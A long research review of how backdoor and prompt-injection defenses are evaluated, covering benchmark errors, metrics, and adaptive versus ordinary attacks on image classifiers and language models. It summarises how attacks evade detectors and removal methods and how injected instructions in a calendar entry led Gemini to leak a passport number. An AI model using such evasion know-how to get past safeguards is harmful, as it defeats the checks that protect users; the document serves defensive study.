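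The reason may be pretraining as well as architecture. People usually fine-tune a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection rather than train one from scratch on a small dataset. Abad and colleagues' transformer reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 72% to 79% for the convolutional networks, which suggests that it was pretrained.

An attacker who poisons only the fine-tuning data adds a backdoor to a network that has already learned the ordinary task. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* argues that knowledge of the task and knowledge of the backdoor are then separate from the start. In its experiments, a poisoning rate of 1% was too low to plant a backdoor in the two smaller transformers, so the rate was raised to 10%. When a convolutional network is compared with a transformer, the training history and poisoning rate can therefore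 differ along with the architecture. Separating these causes would require fine-tuning pretrained networks of both kinds on the same poisoned data.

The ImageNet-1K results also suggest that transformers are not always harder to defend. Under Metasift, the transformer had the best result of the four networks, with an accuracy of about 80% and an attack success rate close to zero.

### Simple attacks, hard attacks and chance

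A defense that stops difficult attacks can still fail against easy ones, though researchers often assume otherwise. Abad and colleagues found this with Incompatibility Clustering, which groups training examples to separate the poisoned ones from the rest. On CIFAR-100, BadNets still had an average attack success rate of 93.8% against this defense, compared with about 98% without any defense. Zhang and colleagues, who compared 12 defenses against 14 attacks, write that all the defenses work perfectly on BadNets. This does not contradict the first finding, because they did not test Incompatibility Clustering and took some of their results from earlier papers. But someone who read only their comparison might think that any published defense can stop a simple patch attack like BadNets.

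Every defense in Zhang and colleagues' comparison failed against at least one attack. Abad and colleagues had particular trouble defending against the clean-label attack Narcissus. On CIFAR-100, the defenses Metasift and AIBD reduced its attack success rate only by lowering clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace did better, with an attack success rate of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%.

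Language models show the same division. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) compares defenses on several model families. On Qwen2.5-7B, the defenses BEEAR and CRoW reduced the average ASR to about 10% when the attacker had changed the answers in the training examples. When the answers were correct, the ASR stayed at about 85%. On Gemma-2-9B, the figures were about 14% and 87%. The kind of attack made far more difference than the choice between these two models.

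These failures are harder to judge than the one on BadNets because each result has to be compared with the defense's original paper. Abad and colleagues explain that each defense has its own assumptions, so their experiments do not follow a single threat model. A failure on Narcissus is a disclosed limit if the original paper promises protection only against attackers who change labels, but it may well fall inside the claim if the paper doesn't mention labels.

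Chance affects the results too. Abad and colleagues repeated one setting ten times, with BadNets at a poisoning rate of 0.5% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. Clean accuracy was stable for most defenses, but the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of them. They can hardly have repeated many other settings, because the 13 defenses, three datasets, four architectures, five attacks and four poisoning rates in their main comparison make 3,120 combinations, more than the number of runs that finished. The averages over many runs are therefore more reliable than the result for any one combination. A user who applies a defense also gets a single run, and she can't tell whether chance made it work better than usual.

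Abad and colleagues tested three detectors: Neural Cleanse, a later trigger-inversion method called Unicorn, and BAN, which four of the researchers had helped develop. They poisoned ten models and counted how many each detector identified. The detectors caught successful BadNets and AdvDoor backdoors in different architectures but missed successful Narcissus backdoors. On average, they did slightly better on ResNet-18 than on the other networks. Unicorn couldn't process MNIST's grayscale images without changes to its code.

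Ten models are too few to estimate a detection rate precisely. A detector that misses one backdoored model in four would still catch all ten about 6% of the time. The test also doesn't measure false alarms, because Abad and colleagues describe using only poisoned models.

### A consistency score that a ruined model can pass

To measure how much a defense depends on the dataset, Abad and colleagues introduced the Mean Absolute Difference Score (MADS). An experiment $e$ is one combination of settings, such as the attack and the architecture, which they repeat on every dataset $D_i$ in the collection $D$. For a defense $d$, they take the average ASR across the datasets, $\mu_{d,e}$, and measure how far the ASR on each dataset lies from it. The score is the average distance over all $E$ experiments:

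$$\text{MADS}_d=\frac{1}{E\,|D|}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{|D|}\Big|\text{ASR}^{D_i}_{d,e}-\mu_{d,e}\Big|$$

A low score means that the ASR is similar on all datasets. Suppose a defense leaves an ASR of 5% on MNIST, 10% on CIFAR-100 and 60% on ImageNet-1K. The average is 25%, the distances from it are 20, 15 and 35 points, and the score is 70/3, or 23.3. Two much worse defenses get better scores:

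| Hypothetical defense | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K | MADS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works on two datasets | 5% | 10% | 60% | 23.3 |
| Has no effect | 100% | 98% | 99% | 0.7 |
| Ruins every model, so that it never outputs the target label | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

In the experiments by Abad and colleagues, only Trap and Replace, I-BAU and PDB had scores near zero. On ImageNet-1K, I-BAU's accuracy was 1% to 2%, and that of Trap and Replace was 12% to 15%. PDB did not finish on ImageNet-1K, so its score can reflect only the other two datasets. They point out these failures and do not treat the three defenses as successes.

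The score also depends on how reliably the attack works on each dataset. On a ResNet-18 without any defense, Blended had an average ASR of 100% on MNIST, 51% on CIFAR-100 and 85% on ImageNet-1K. A defense that did nothing would get a MADS of about 18 from these figures. A fairer measure would compare the ASR with and without the defense on each dataset and count only models that still work.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) make the same point in *TARE* about any test that measures only the ASR. They argue that the test also needs a minimum clean accuracy, because destroying the model is one way to pass. Even good overall accuracy can hide damage to part of the model. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* describes one repair of a CIFAR-100 model in which the ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but accuracy on one class fell by between 24 and 26 points. With 100 equally common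 classes, a 25-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.25 points.

### Are default settings a fair test?

Abad and colleagues did not tune the defenses, which they concede probably made several perform worse than they could. Default settings usually come from experiments on small datasets, so it is unsurprising that some fail on a dataset with 1,000 classes.

*BackdoorBench* reports that most attacks and defenses are sensitive to a few critical settings. For NAD, the important one is how strongly the model is trained to imitate the fine-tuned copy. Setting it too high severely reduces clean accuracy, while setting it too low lets the Blended backdoor survive. A different value might have saved some of NAD's accuracy on ImageNet-1K, so the default result doesn't prove that the method can't work there.

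Abad and colleagues reply that default settings are the only fair and realistic choice. They found that most papers choose their settings by experiment and give no clear method for choosing them in an unknown situation. Tuned results can also be too optimistic, because a user who doesn't know the trigger can't tune a defense that way. According to Xu, Xu and Zhu, BackdoorBench chooses the threshold for ANP, a defense that deletes suspicious neurons, based on the attack's success on the test set. They call this an oracle because no real defender has that information.

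Some developers have tried to avoid the problem. *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019), which proposes one of the defenses that Veldanda and Garg tested, explains that the best value of one setting depends on the strength of the attack. When the attack is unknown, the paper recommends combining several models that use different values, which takes more computing but requires no knowledge of the trigger.

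The objection is strongest for defenses that ruined the model. A user would notice at once that NAD had reduced her ImageNet-1K classifier's accuracy to 0.1%, and she could then try other settings or give up on the method. She would lose time, but she wouldn't trust the ruined model.

BaDExpert's failure is more dangerous because nothing the user could measure would show her that the settings need changing. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy stayed above 80% while the ASR was between 67% and 99%, depending on the poisoning rate. The original paper says that differently trained models may need different thresholds, but also reports that one fixed threshold kept the ASR below 20% for every attack on CIFAR-10, with a loss of at most 5% in clean accuracy. Someone with a CIFAR-100 model could reasonably take that result as a reason to leave the threshold alone.

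## BackdoorBench: how a training schedule changed the measured cost of defenses

A defense can lower the attack success rate (ASR) just by ruining the model, so benchmarks also measure how much clean accuracy the model loses. In October 2026, Xu, Xu and Zhu reported that BackdoorBench had measured this loss incorrectly for three attacks. The benchmark had trained the poisoned models badly, so some defenses seemed to improve them. Two papers then used such gains as evidence that their own defenses did not reduce accuracy.

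### Two numbers and a rating

*BackdoorBench* gives researchers one common setup, because differences between setups can lead to "misleading, biased or even false conclusions". It has run 11,492 pairs of attack and defense. For each pair, it records the ASR that remains and the clean accuracy that the poisoned model has lost. The defense effectiveness rating combines the two:

$$\text{DER}=\tfrac12\big[\max(0,\Delta A)-\max(0,\Delta Q)+1\big]$$

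Here $\Delta A$ is the fall in ASR and $\Delta Q$ the fall in clean accuracy. A defense that changes nothing gets 0.5. If it lowers the ASR from 97% to 2% and clean accuracy from 92% to 90%, it gets ½(0.95 − 0.02 + 1), or 0.965. If clean accuracy instead rises from 90% to 93%, $\Delta Q$ is negative and the formula replaces it with zero. The rating is then 0.975, the same as if accuracy had not changed.

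$\Delta Q$ can include accuracy changes unrelated to removing the backdoor. A defense such as fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a few clean images, changes any model, whether or not it has a backdoor. It may damage knowledge unrelated to the trigger or improve a model that was weak to begin with. The poisoned model's accuracy alone isn't enough to separate these effects from the effect of removing the backdoor.

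### A twin without the backdoor

As a control, Xu, Xu and Zhu propose training a twin model with the same recipe and random seed but without the poison. They run the same defense on both models. The hypothetical accuracies below show what the twin adds.

| Model | Before the defense | After the defense | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained, poisoned | 92% | 91% | 1 |
| Its twin | 94% | 93.5% | 0.5 |
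| Poorly trained, poisoned | 90% | 93% | −3 |
| Its twin | 91.5% | 93.5% | −2 |

In the well-trained pair, the poisoned model lost one point of accuracy, but its twin, which had no backdoor to remove, also lost half a point. In the poorly trained pair, the defense seems to have removed a backdoor and raised the poisoned model's accuracy by three points. The twin gained two points from the same treatment, so most of the gain probably came from the extra training.

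They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so their twins normally had ten poisoned images among 50,000, and they rejected any twin whose ASR exceeded 5%. When they bypassed the restriction and trained twins without poisoned images, the tare changed by at most 0.35 points. Abad and colleagues had also run defenses on unpoisoned models and recommended doing so.

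### A learning rate that never dropped

Training usually starts with a high learning rate and ends with a low one, which lets the network settle. For most attacks on CIFAR-10, BackdoorBench trains for 100 epochs and lowers the rate along a cosine curve:

$$\eta_t=\frac{0.01}{2}\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{100}\Big)$$

The rate $\eta_t$ starts at 0.01, is half that at epoch 50, and is almost zero at the end.

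Three of the sixteen attacks in the code instead divide the learning rate by ten at epochs 100, 200, 300 and 400. These are WaNet, BPP, which reduces the range of colors in the image, and Input-Aware, which generates a different trigger for each image. The steps suit the code released by the attacks' inventors, which trains for 600 or 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench kept the steps but shortened the training to 100 epochs. The first drop was due just as training ended, so the rate stayed at 0.01 throughout.

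Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) published these settings in the supplementary material to *BackdoorBench*, which lists the steps for WaNet and Input-Aware in the same table as the 100 epochs. They explain that they used the values suggested in the original papers where there were any, because searching for the best settings for every method would take too much computing. This policy may be why the steps were used in a run too short for them.

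The three attacks produced the three least accurate models in 30 of 31 leaderboard comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with up to 5% poisoned data. On PreAct-ResNet18, the benchmark's standard network, these models were less accurate than those from the other attacks by about two points on CIFAR-10 and about six on CIFAR-100.

Fine-tuning raises weak models to an accuracy determined by the fine-tuning itself and leaves strong ones roughly where they were. Across eleven CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard, it shrank the range of accuracies from 31 points to 3.5. For a weak model, the reported accuracy loss is therefore mostly the difference between its starting accuracy and the level fine-tuning brings it to. A model that goes from 90% to 93% has a reported loss of −3 points, however easy or hard the backdoor was to remove.

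Xu, Xu and Zhu found that 76% of the WaNet twin's improvement came in the first five epochs of fine-tuning, when the learning rate had hardly begun to fall, so the defense does more than complete the interrupted training schedule.

### Changing only the schedule

To test whether the schedule was the cause, they trained WaNet and BadNets models on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the data poisoned, using both schedules and changing nothing else. They trained eleven poisoned models and eleven twins for each combination of attack and schedule. The last column gives the twins' average loss after fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD.

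| Attack | Schedule | Twin's accuracy before the defense | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Steps, never reached (original) | 91.50% | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Cosine | 94.18% | +0.78 |
| BadNets | Cosine (original) | 93.71% | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Steps, never reached | 91.09% | −2.08 |

The sign of the loss followed the schedule in 131 of 132 combinations of twin and defense. The 95% interval around each average extends at most 0.35 points on either side, so chance cannot explain the reversals. The researchers recorded the expected signs before training with the swapped schedules, though they already knew the results for the original ones.

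The results for the poisoned WaNet models also changed with the schedule. The three defenses raised these models' accuracy by an average of 3.07 points with the original schedule and 0.25 points with the cosine schedule, a gain too small to distinguish from zero.

The reversal also appeared with BPP, on CIFAR-100 and on a different network, VGG19. The researchers deliberately reproduced the problem in BackdoorBox, a separate collection of attacks and defenses. Its WaNet training normally lasts 200 epochs, with the first learning-rate drop at epoch 150. When they stopped training at epoch 100, fine-tuning raised the twin's accuracy by 6.10 points. When they moved the drops to epochs 50 and 75, fine-tuning changed the twin's accuracy by only 0.01 points. Pruning, which deletes neurons without further training, lowered accuracy under both schedules.

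BackdoorBox also gives the clearest example of an accuracy gain unrelated to backdoor removal. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of the poorly trained poisoned WaNet models by 8.24 points but did not bring the attack success rate down to 5% in any of them.

### What eight defenses cost a clean model

Xu, Xu and Zhu ran eight of BackdoorBench's defenses on BadNets models with the normal cosine schedule. The table includes SAU and I-BAU, which both retrain the model using adversarial examples.

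| Defense | Points lost, poisoned model | Points lost, twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL | 9.39 | 33.20 |

Every defense lowered the twin's accuracy, and half of them lowered it more than they lowered the poisoned model's. This is possible because poisoning had already lowered the poisoned models' accuracy by about two points, leaving less for the defenses to remove.

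ABL did by far the most damage. It relies on networks learning poisoned examples faster than ordinary ones. According to Wu and colleagues, it always sets aside 1% of the training data as poisoned and later trains the network to get those examples wrong. In clean data, that 1% consists of ordinary images, so the network unlearns part of its real task. All eleven BadNets twins lost more than 20 points, as did 41 of 50 twins in a wider comparison of attacks. Using ABL as a precaution on clean data would therefore usually make the model much worse.

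Neural Cleanse repairs a model only if its detector raises an alarm. It raised false alarms on five of the eleven twins and missed three of the eleven backdoored models. The five repaired twins lost an average of 2.71 points. The average in the table understates this loss because it counts the six unrepaired twins as zero. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that the detection step was very unstable across five random seeds.

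ANP would lower a clean model's accuracy more in practice than BackdoorBench's results suggest, because BackdoorBench sets ANP's threshold using the ASR, which a real defender doesn't know. On a clean twin, the ASR is only noise, and ANP often deletes very little. When Xu, Xu and Zhu chose the threshold from clean accuracy alone, the twin's accuracy loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

The amount of clean data the defender has also affects the accuracy loss. In a separate test on models without backdoors, fine-pruning lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the training set and by 0.28 points when she had all of it. Accuracy losses therefore can't be compared directly between papers that give the defender different amounts of data.

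A user who doesn't know whether her model has a backdoor needs both columns of the table. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, her expected cost is

$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{twin}}+p\,c_{\text{poisoned}}$$

On the poisoned model, fine-pruning appears to have a lower cost than fine-tuning. But at $p = 10\%$, its expected cost is 0.92 points, compared with 0.22 for fine-tuning, and fine-tuning's expected cost stays lower until $p$ reaches about 43%. Four pairs of defenses reversed order in this way on BadNets. The researchers found these reversals only after their planned ranking test had failed, and none of them held up on WaNet or Blended.

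### Papers that relied on the affected results

Of 252 papers that cite BackdoorBench, 48 propose a defense against backdoors already in a model or its training data. One person read these 48 in full, and no one checked the classification independently. Thirteen papers reused the benchmark's poisoned models, and two claimed that a defense had no cost, a claim that depended on the affected attacks.

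*Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024) proposes the defense TSBD and reports an average accuracy of 91.70% after the defense, compared with 91.34% for the undefended models. Xu, Xu and Zhu re-ran the released code and found that TSBD raised the accuracy of a poorly trained WaNet model by 1.11 points but lowered that of its well-trained twin by 2.59 points. Without the two affected attacks, average accuracy is lower with TSBD than without it.

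The other paper, on a defense called CGD, reports a 3.4% improvement for WaNet. In the re-run, CGD raised the poorly trained twin's accuracy by 2.43 points and lowered the well-trained twin's by 0.41.

The TSBD paper includes a test on clean models, and its appendix concludes that most of the defenses compared, including TSBD, barely damage a model without a backdoor. Such a test can show whether a defense is safe to use on clean models, but it could explain the gain on WaNet only if the clean model were trained with WaNet's schedule.

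This affects the two papers only modestly. Each would have to drop a sentence about accuracy, but its evidence that the defense removes backdoors does not depend on that sentence. However, none of the 48 papers mentions that the three attacks produce under-trained models.

### An error in the test

BackdoorBench's developers shortened a training run, and a routine setting stopped working. Like the extra epochs that caused errors in MNTD, this change involved no adaptive attacker, but here the defenses weren't at fault. Fine-tuning improves an under-trained model, and a user who receives such a model benefits from it. The accuracy figures were correct, but it was a mistake to treat the gain as a measure of how much accuracy is lost by removing a backdoor, or to compare it with results for well-trained models.

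The training schedule can also affect how well the defenses work. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD reduced the ASR to 5% or less in all 33 combinations of model and defense when the BadNets models were well trained, but in only 15 of 33 when they were under-trained. If a defense's claimed threat model covers under-trained models, missing that threshold on them is a non-adaptive failure of the defense.

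The training schedule can also weaken the attack. WaNet reached an ASR of 90% in all eleven models with the cosine schedule, but in only eight of eleven with the original one. A leaderboard result from a single run may therefore come from testing a defense against a backdoor that barely worked.

### What the twin leaves open

The correction affects comparisons between attacks, averages over several attacks, and claims that a defense improves on having no defense. It doesn't change how defenses rank by accuracy drop within one attack, because they all start from the same poisoned model and a different starting accuracy shifts every drop by the same amount.

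Comparing a poisoned model with its twin also can't show exactly how much accuracy is lost by removing the backdoor. In the invented well-trained pair, the defense lowered the poisoned model's accuracy by half a point more than its twin's, which suggests a loss of 0.5 points. But the poisoned model also ended 2.5 points below the twin, and it was already two points behind before the defense began. Those two points should count only if the defense would have restored them in a model without a backdoor. For seven real defenses on BadNets, leaving out ABL, the average loss is 0.36 points if we compare the drops in accuracy and 2.42 if we compare the final accuracies.

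Xu, Xu and Zhu tried to settle this by weakening clean models in two ways. The defenses repaired much of the damage from wrong labels on a small share of the images, but hardly any of the damage from a smaller training set. Removing the backdoor would account for 64% of the reported cost or none of it, depending on which kind of damage poisoning resembles. They therefore publish the twin's loss beside the reported cost without subtracting it.

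Some attacks don't allow a usable twin. For SIG, which overlays a wave pattern, most twins responded to the trigger too often to count as clean. The pattern seems to mislead even models that were never trained on it, much like the natural trojans in TrojAI.

All the image experiments used the small images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and most used BackdoorBench's own code. The reversal held when the researchers poisoned 5% of the data instead of 10%. At 1%, most of the attacks failed to plant a working backdoor, so the researchers counted their predictions for that rate as failed.

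## Why ordinary tests and adaptive attacks cannot replace each other

Most of the failures described so far did not require an attacker who had studied the defense. They still matter, because adaptive attacks, as researchers carry them out in practice, miss failures that an ordinary test finds immediately. Many security researchers would nevertheless treat them as a side issue, because a serious attacker does study the defense, and ordinary tests show nothing about such an attacker.

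### The case against non-adaptive tests

Carlini and colleagues, writing about adversarial examples, consider an evaluation against non-adaptive attacks "of very limited utility". They start from Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works, and see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defense. The principle fits backdoor defenses well because an attacker can run the public code for Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD on her own model and release the model only if it passes.

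Carlini and colleagues also argue for adaptive testing when the concern is chance rather than attackers. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. A capable adversary searches for the failure deliberately. If she can't find one, chance is unlikely to produce one either, so on this view a good adaptive test also covers ordinary variation.

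Published defenses show why adaptive attacks are needed. An attack on an image classifier usually follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the network's error. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) found that seven of nine defenses from a leading conference relied on making the gradient useless. Images that fooled the network still existed, but the standard attacks could no longer find them. For example, some defenses cleaned each image with a step that had no usable gradient. Since a cleaned image is almost identical to the original, the researchers calculated the gradient as if the cleaning step did nothing. With this and similar techniques, they bypassed six of the defenses completely and one partly.

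Developers responded by testing against adaptive attacks themselves. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report that the share of new defenses tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020. The researchers examined 13 recent defenses and bypassed all of them using only known techniques. Many developers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without changing it to suit their own defense.

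The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 defenses against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. One defense, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model keeps following it. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search adapted to the defense succeeded more than 95% of the time.

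Carlini co-wrote all four papers, so they are not independent of each other, but the developers of 12 of the 13 defenses in the 2020 study acknowledged that the attacks worked. The developers of the thirteenth did not reply.

### What adaptive tests leave out

The claim that adaptive tests cover ordinary variation is correct for a perfect search over everything the threat model allows. Let $F(a,c)$ be the share of cases in which a defense fails against attack $a$ under conditions $c$, such as the dataset, the number of classes and the network. If the threat model allows the attacks $A$ and the conditions $C$, then

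$$\max_{a\in A,\ c\in C}F(a,c)\ \ge\ \max_{a\in A}F(a,c_0)$$

The left side is the true worst case. The right side is the most an adaptive test can find if the researchers fix the conditions at $c_0$. An ordinary test keeps a standard attack and varies the conditions, so it can also fall short of the worst case. Two hypothetical detectors show how much the results can differ. The figures are the shares of backdoored models that each detector misses.

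| | Standard attack, ten classes | Standard attack, two classes | Adaptive attack, ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 3% | 100% | 8% |
| Detector B | 3% | 4% | 95% |

Someone who ran only the adaptive test would choose detector A, and someone who ran only the ordinary tests would choose detector B.

Detector A partly resembles Neural Cleanse, which labels every two-class model clean. Unlike a one-in-a-billion event, this failure happens every time, so testing a single backdoored two-class model reveals it. An adversary who works only on ten-class models will never find it, however capable she is. The customer normally chooses the number of classes, so researchers who simulate an attacker have little reason to vary it. A real attacker who knew about the weakness could look for customers with two-class tasks. A list of ordinary failures would therefore be a good starting point for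 an adaptive attacker too.

Published adaptive tests usually cover few conditions. Athalye and colleagues attacked each defense only on datasets for which its developers claimed robustness, and skipped MNIST if the developers also claimed robustness on a larger dataset. That is enough to refute a claim, but it doesn't show where else the defense fails. In papers on backdoor defenses, adaptive tests can be much narrower than the ordinary ones. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, the ordinary tests cover four datasets and five architectures, while one adaptive attack covers only CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18. Both adaptive attacks in *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) use a poisoning rate of 5%, so they cannot show whether the defense depends on that rate.

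Tests with adaptive attacks are narrow partly because of the work they require. Tramèr and colleagues insist that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs an attack designed for it. A computer can repeat an ordinary test on another dataset unattended, but an expert may have to work on an adaptive attack again.

The search for attacks can also miss ones that work. On a selection of the defenses and scenarios they tested, Nasr and colleagues' automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the more than 500 participants in their public competition together succeeded every time. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

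An adaptive attack can do worse than one that ignores the defense. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defenses for Google's Gemini 2.0 model. The researchers hid malicious instructions in a calendar entry that the model read for the user, to try to make it leak the user's passport number. They used three automated methods to search for the most effective wording. For the non-adaptive attacks, they ran the search against Gemini without a defense, then tried the result on the defended model. For the adaptive attacks, they ran the search against the defended model from the start.

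The adaptive version did at least as well in 16 of the 24 combinations of defense and search method, and worse in the other eight, though in two of those by only 0.2 percentage points. An attacker would choose the best method available, so the table gives the highest ASR among the three methods.

| Defense | Best non-adaptive attack | Best adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of attacks in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
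| Markers around untrusted text | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Paraphrasing of untrusted text | 77.4% | 95.2% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| Filter for unusual text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Model checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that sees untrusted text and response | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Classifier that sees user's request and response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

The adaptive attacks succeeded more often than the non-adaptive ones against six of the eight defenses. But for the classifier that compares the untrusted text with the response, a tester who ran only adaptive attacks would have reported an ASR of 14.8%, even though text written without any knowledge of the classifier succeeded 68.2% of the time. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defended model gave the search poor feedback, because when nearly every attempt fails, there is little to show which failures came close.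 The undefended model gave clearer feedback, and the text found by searching against it happened to get past the defense too.

A careful tester would avoid this mistake by including the non-adaptive text among her candidates. Carlini and colleagues recommend such a check and consider it a warning sign if the transferred attack does better. The Gemini results are therefore a reason to run both kinds of attack, and they don't count against adaptive testing itself. Shi and colleagues also used only one scenario because of the computing required. Both versions of the attack used optimized text, so the comparison shows how an adaptive search can go wrong, but not how well a defense works on a different task.

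Testing with attacks of either kind also doesn't measure false alarms on clean models, since a clean model has no attacker. Carlini and colleagues recognize this problem for adversarial examples and ask researchers to report clean accuracy and, for defenses that reject inputs, to show how it changes with the rejection threshold. These are ordinary tests, and a stronger attack cannot replace them.

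### What ordinary tests leave out

Passing ordinary tests, in turn, does not show that a defense can withstand a determined attacker. *TED-LaST* (2025), which proposes its own defense, describes how adaptive attacks weaken three earlier ones. An attacker can weaken SCAn by making the network's internal representations of poisoned images resemble those of clean images, and STRIP by making the model less confident about blended images that contain the trigger. TeCo compares how the model responds to an input under different amounts of image corruption, and an attacker can make those responses consistent.

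An adaptive attack that defeats SCAn may count as a failure within the defense's claim, because Tang and colleagues included attackers who know the defense, provided that they only poison the training data. Whether a threat model covers an adaptive attack or an ordinary change of conditions therefore depends on the defense.

Removal methods have a similar problem. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) examined image classifiers after several methods had reduced the ASR, the usual measure, to a very low level. Brief further training on a small number of poisoned examples restored the backdoors. The same training did not give clean models a working backdoor, so the repairs had evidently left part of the original backdoor in place. Because an attacker can seldom retrain a model that someone else has repaired, the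 researchers also developed an attack that alters only the inputs. It raised the ASR by an average of 66 percentage points.

An ordinary test would have missed this however many datasets it used, because it measures the response to the original trigger, and that response had disappeared. The models that did resist retraining were ones that Min and colleagues had repaired with the attacker's actual trigger and the correct labels, which no real user could do.

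Min and colleagues propose a removal method, PAM, that pushes the model further away from its backdoored state. After the retraining attack, the average ASR stayed below 8% on all three datasets they tested. But PAM has a setting for the strength of the push, and on CIFAR-10 they used 0.5 against two of the attacks and 0.9 against the other two. A user doesn't know which attack she is facing. They suggest choosing the value by clean accuracy and report that results change little above 0.3. Ordinary tests would have to check whether this advice also works on a different kind of task, even though PAM is meant to stop an adaptive attack.

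Critics of non-adaptive tests have another reason to want them. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, yet they consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. If a defense can do no more than this, its users need to know that it blocks simple attacks on their own data and models. Adaptive attacks cannot show this, because a detector that stops nothing and one that stops every simple attack may both fail against an expert attacker.

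### Where ordinary variation ends

The line between ordinary tests and adaptive attacks is not always clear, so it helps to place tests on a scale. At one end is variation that nobody chose as an attack, such as the number of classes in the user's task. In the middle are settings that an attacker picks for her own reasons, without studying the defense. At the other end are attacks optimized against the defense.

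| Test | Why the condition arises | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes (Neural Cleanse) | The customer's task | Nobody chose it |
| Longer training of clean models (MNTD) | The model maker's routine | Nobody chose it |
| Less poisoned data (ABS) | The attacker needs no more | Attacker's choice |
| Light training (text detectors) | The attacker wants to change the model as little as possible | Attacker's choice |
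| Heavy training (text detectors) | The attacker wants to make trigger inversion harder | Between attacker's choice and optimization |
| Limit on weight changes (ABS) | The attacker wants to spread the backdoor over many neurons | Close to optimization |
| Training that makes triggered and clean images look alike inside the network | The attacker wants to remove the evidence that detectors use | Optimization |

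Yan and colleagues call both unusually light and unusually heavy training an "adversarial evaluation", but they justify the two differently. They justify light training on general grounds, since a backdoor that changes the model less should be harder to notice. They propose heavy training because they know how trigger inversion works and expect heavy training to disrupt its search for the trigger. Still, neither setting is optimized against a particular detector, and a developer could arrive at either by accident. The scale therefore describes how a condition came about, so the same model can belong at different points on it.

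The weight limit is harder to defend as an ordinary test. Qiu and colleagues chose it to break ABS's assumption that a single neuron can set off the backdoor. Their attack was weaker than it could have been because they did not run ABS during training to see whether its score fell. But an attack designed around a specific defense's assumption is adaptive, even if the trigger is an ordinary white square. Their result at a poisoning rate of 11% did not depend on knowing the defense, so it is a better example of a non-adaptive failure, although later researchers did not reproduce it.

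Attackers can also optimize against a defense without understanding it. MELON, one of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested, runs a model a second time without the user's request and checks whether it takes the same actions. Their automated search reached an ASR of 76% without information about how MELON works. When they gave the search a full description, the ASR rose to 95%. The far end of the scale therefore includes attackers who don't know how a defense works but can try attacks against it repeatedly.

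A failure's position on the scale shows who is likely to encounter it. If the failure occurs under conditions nobody chose, honest users will encounter it regularly, and it can affect clean models as much as backdoored ones. If the failure requires optimization, it matters only when an attacker performs that optimization, which may be rare for a hobby project but likely for a bank.

Qiu and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of failure by whether they depend on the task. They write that an adaptive attack, once developed, works regardless of the dataset or task, whereas their own cases depend on such factors. They offer no experiment to support the claim about adaptive attacks, and other results make it doubtful.

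An attack that succeeds in one setting may not succeed in another. The weight limit hid patch triggers from ABS in one set of tests, but a similar constraint did not when Zhang and colleagues tried it. The input attack by Min and colleagues also weakened, though in that case the defense changed rather than the dataset. When they prepared it against one removal method and used it on models repaired with others, its average attack success rate was 32.1%.

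The Gemini study shows dependence on the task more directly, though in attacks on a model without a defense. One search method, TAP, looked for text in an email that would make Gemini leak a password reset token. Its ASR was 100% when the text could take any form, but only 12.4% when the text had to fit JSON, a structured data format. For passport numbers, the same restriction lowered the ASR only from 99.8% to 94.8%.

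Qiu and colleagues' statement is more plausible if it means that an attacker can adjust her method to each new dataset. Even then, she may need far more effort on one dataset than on another, and an adaptive test on CIFAR-10 alone can't measure the difference.

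## How to test a claimed threat model

Researchers planning ordinary tests can start from known failures. The table lists the main ones, each with a condition that the method depends on but that is missing from its published claim.

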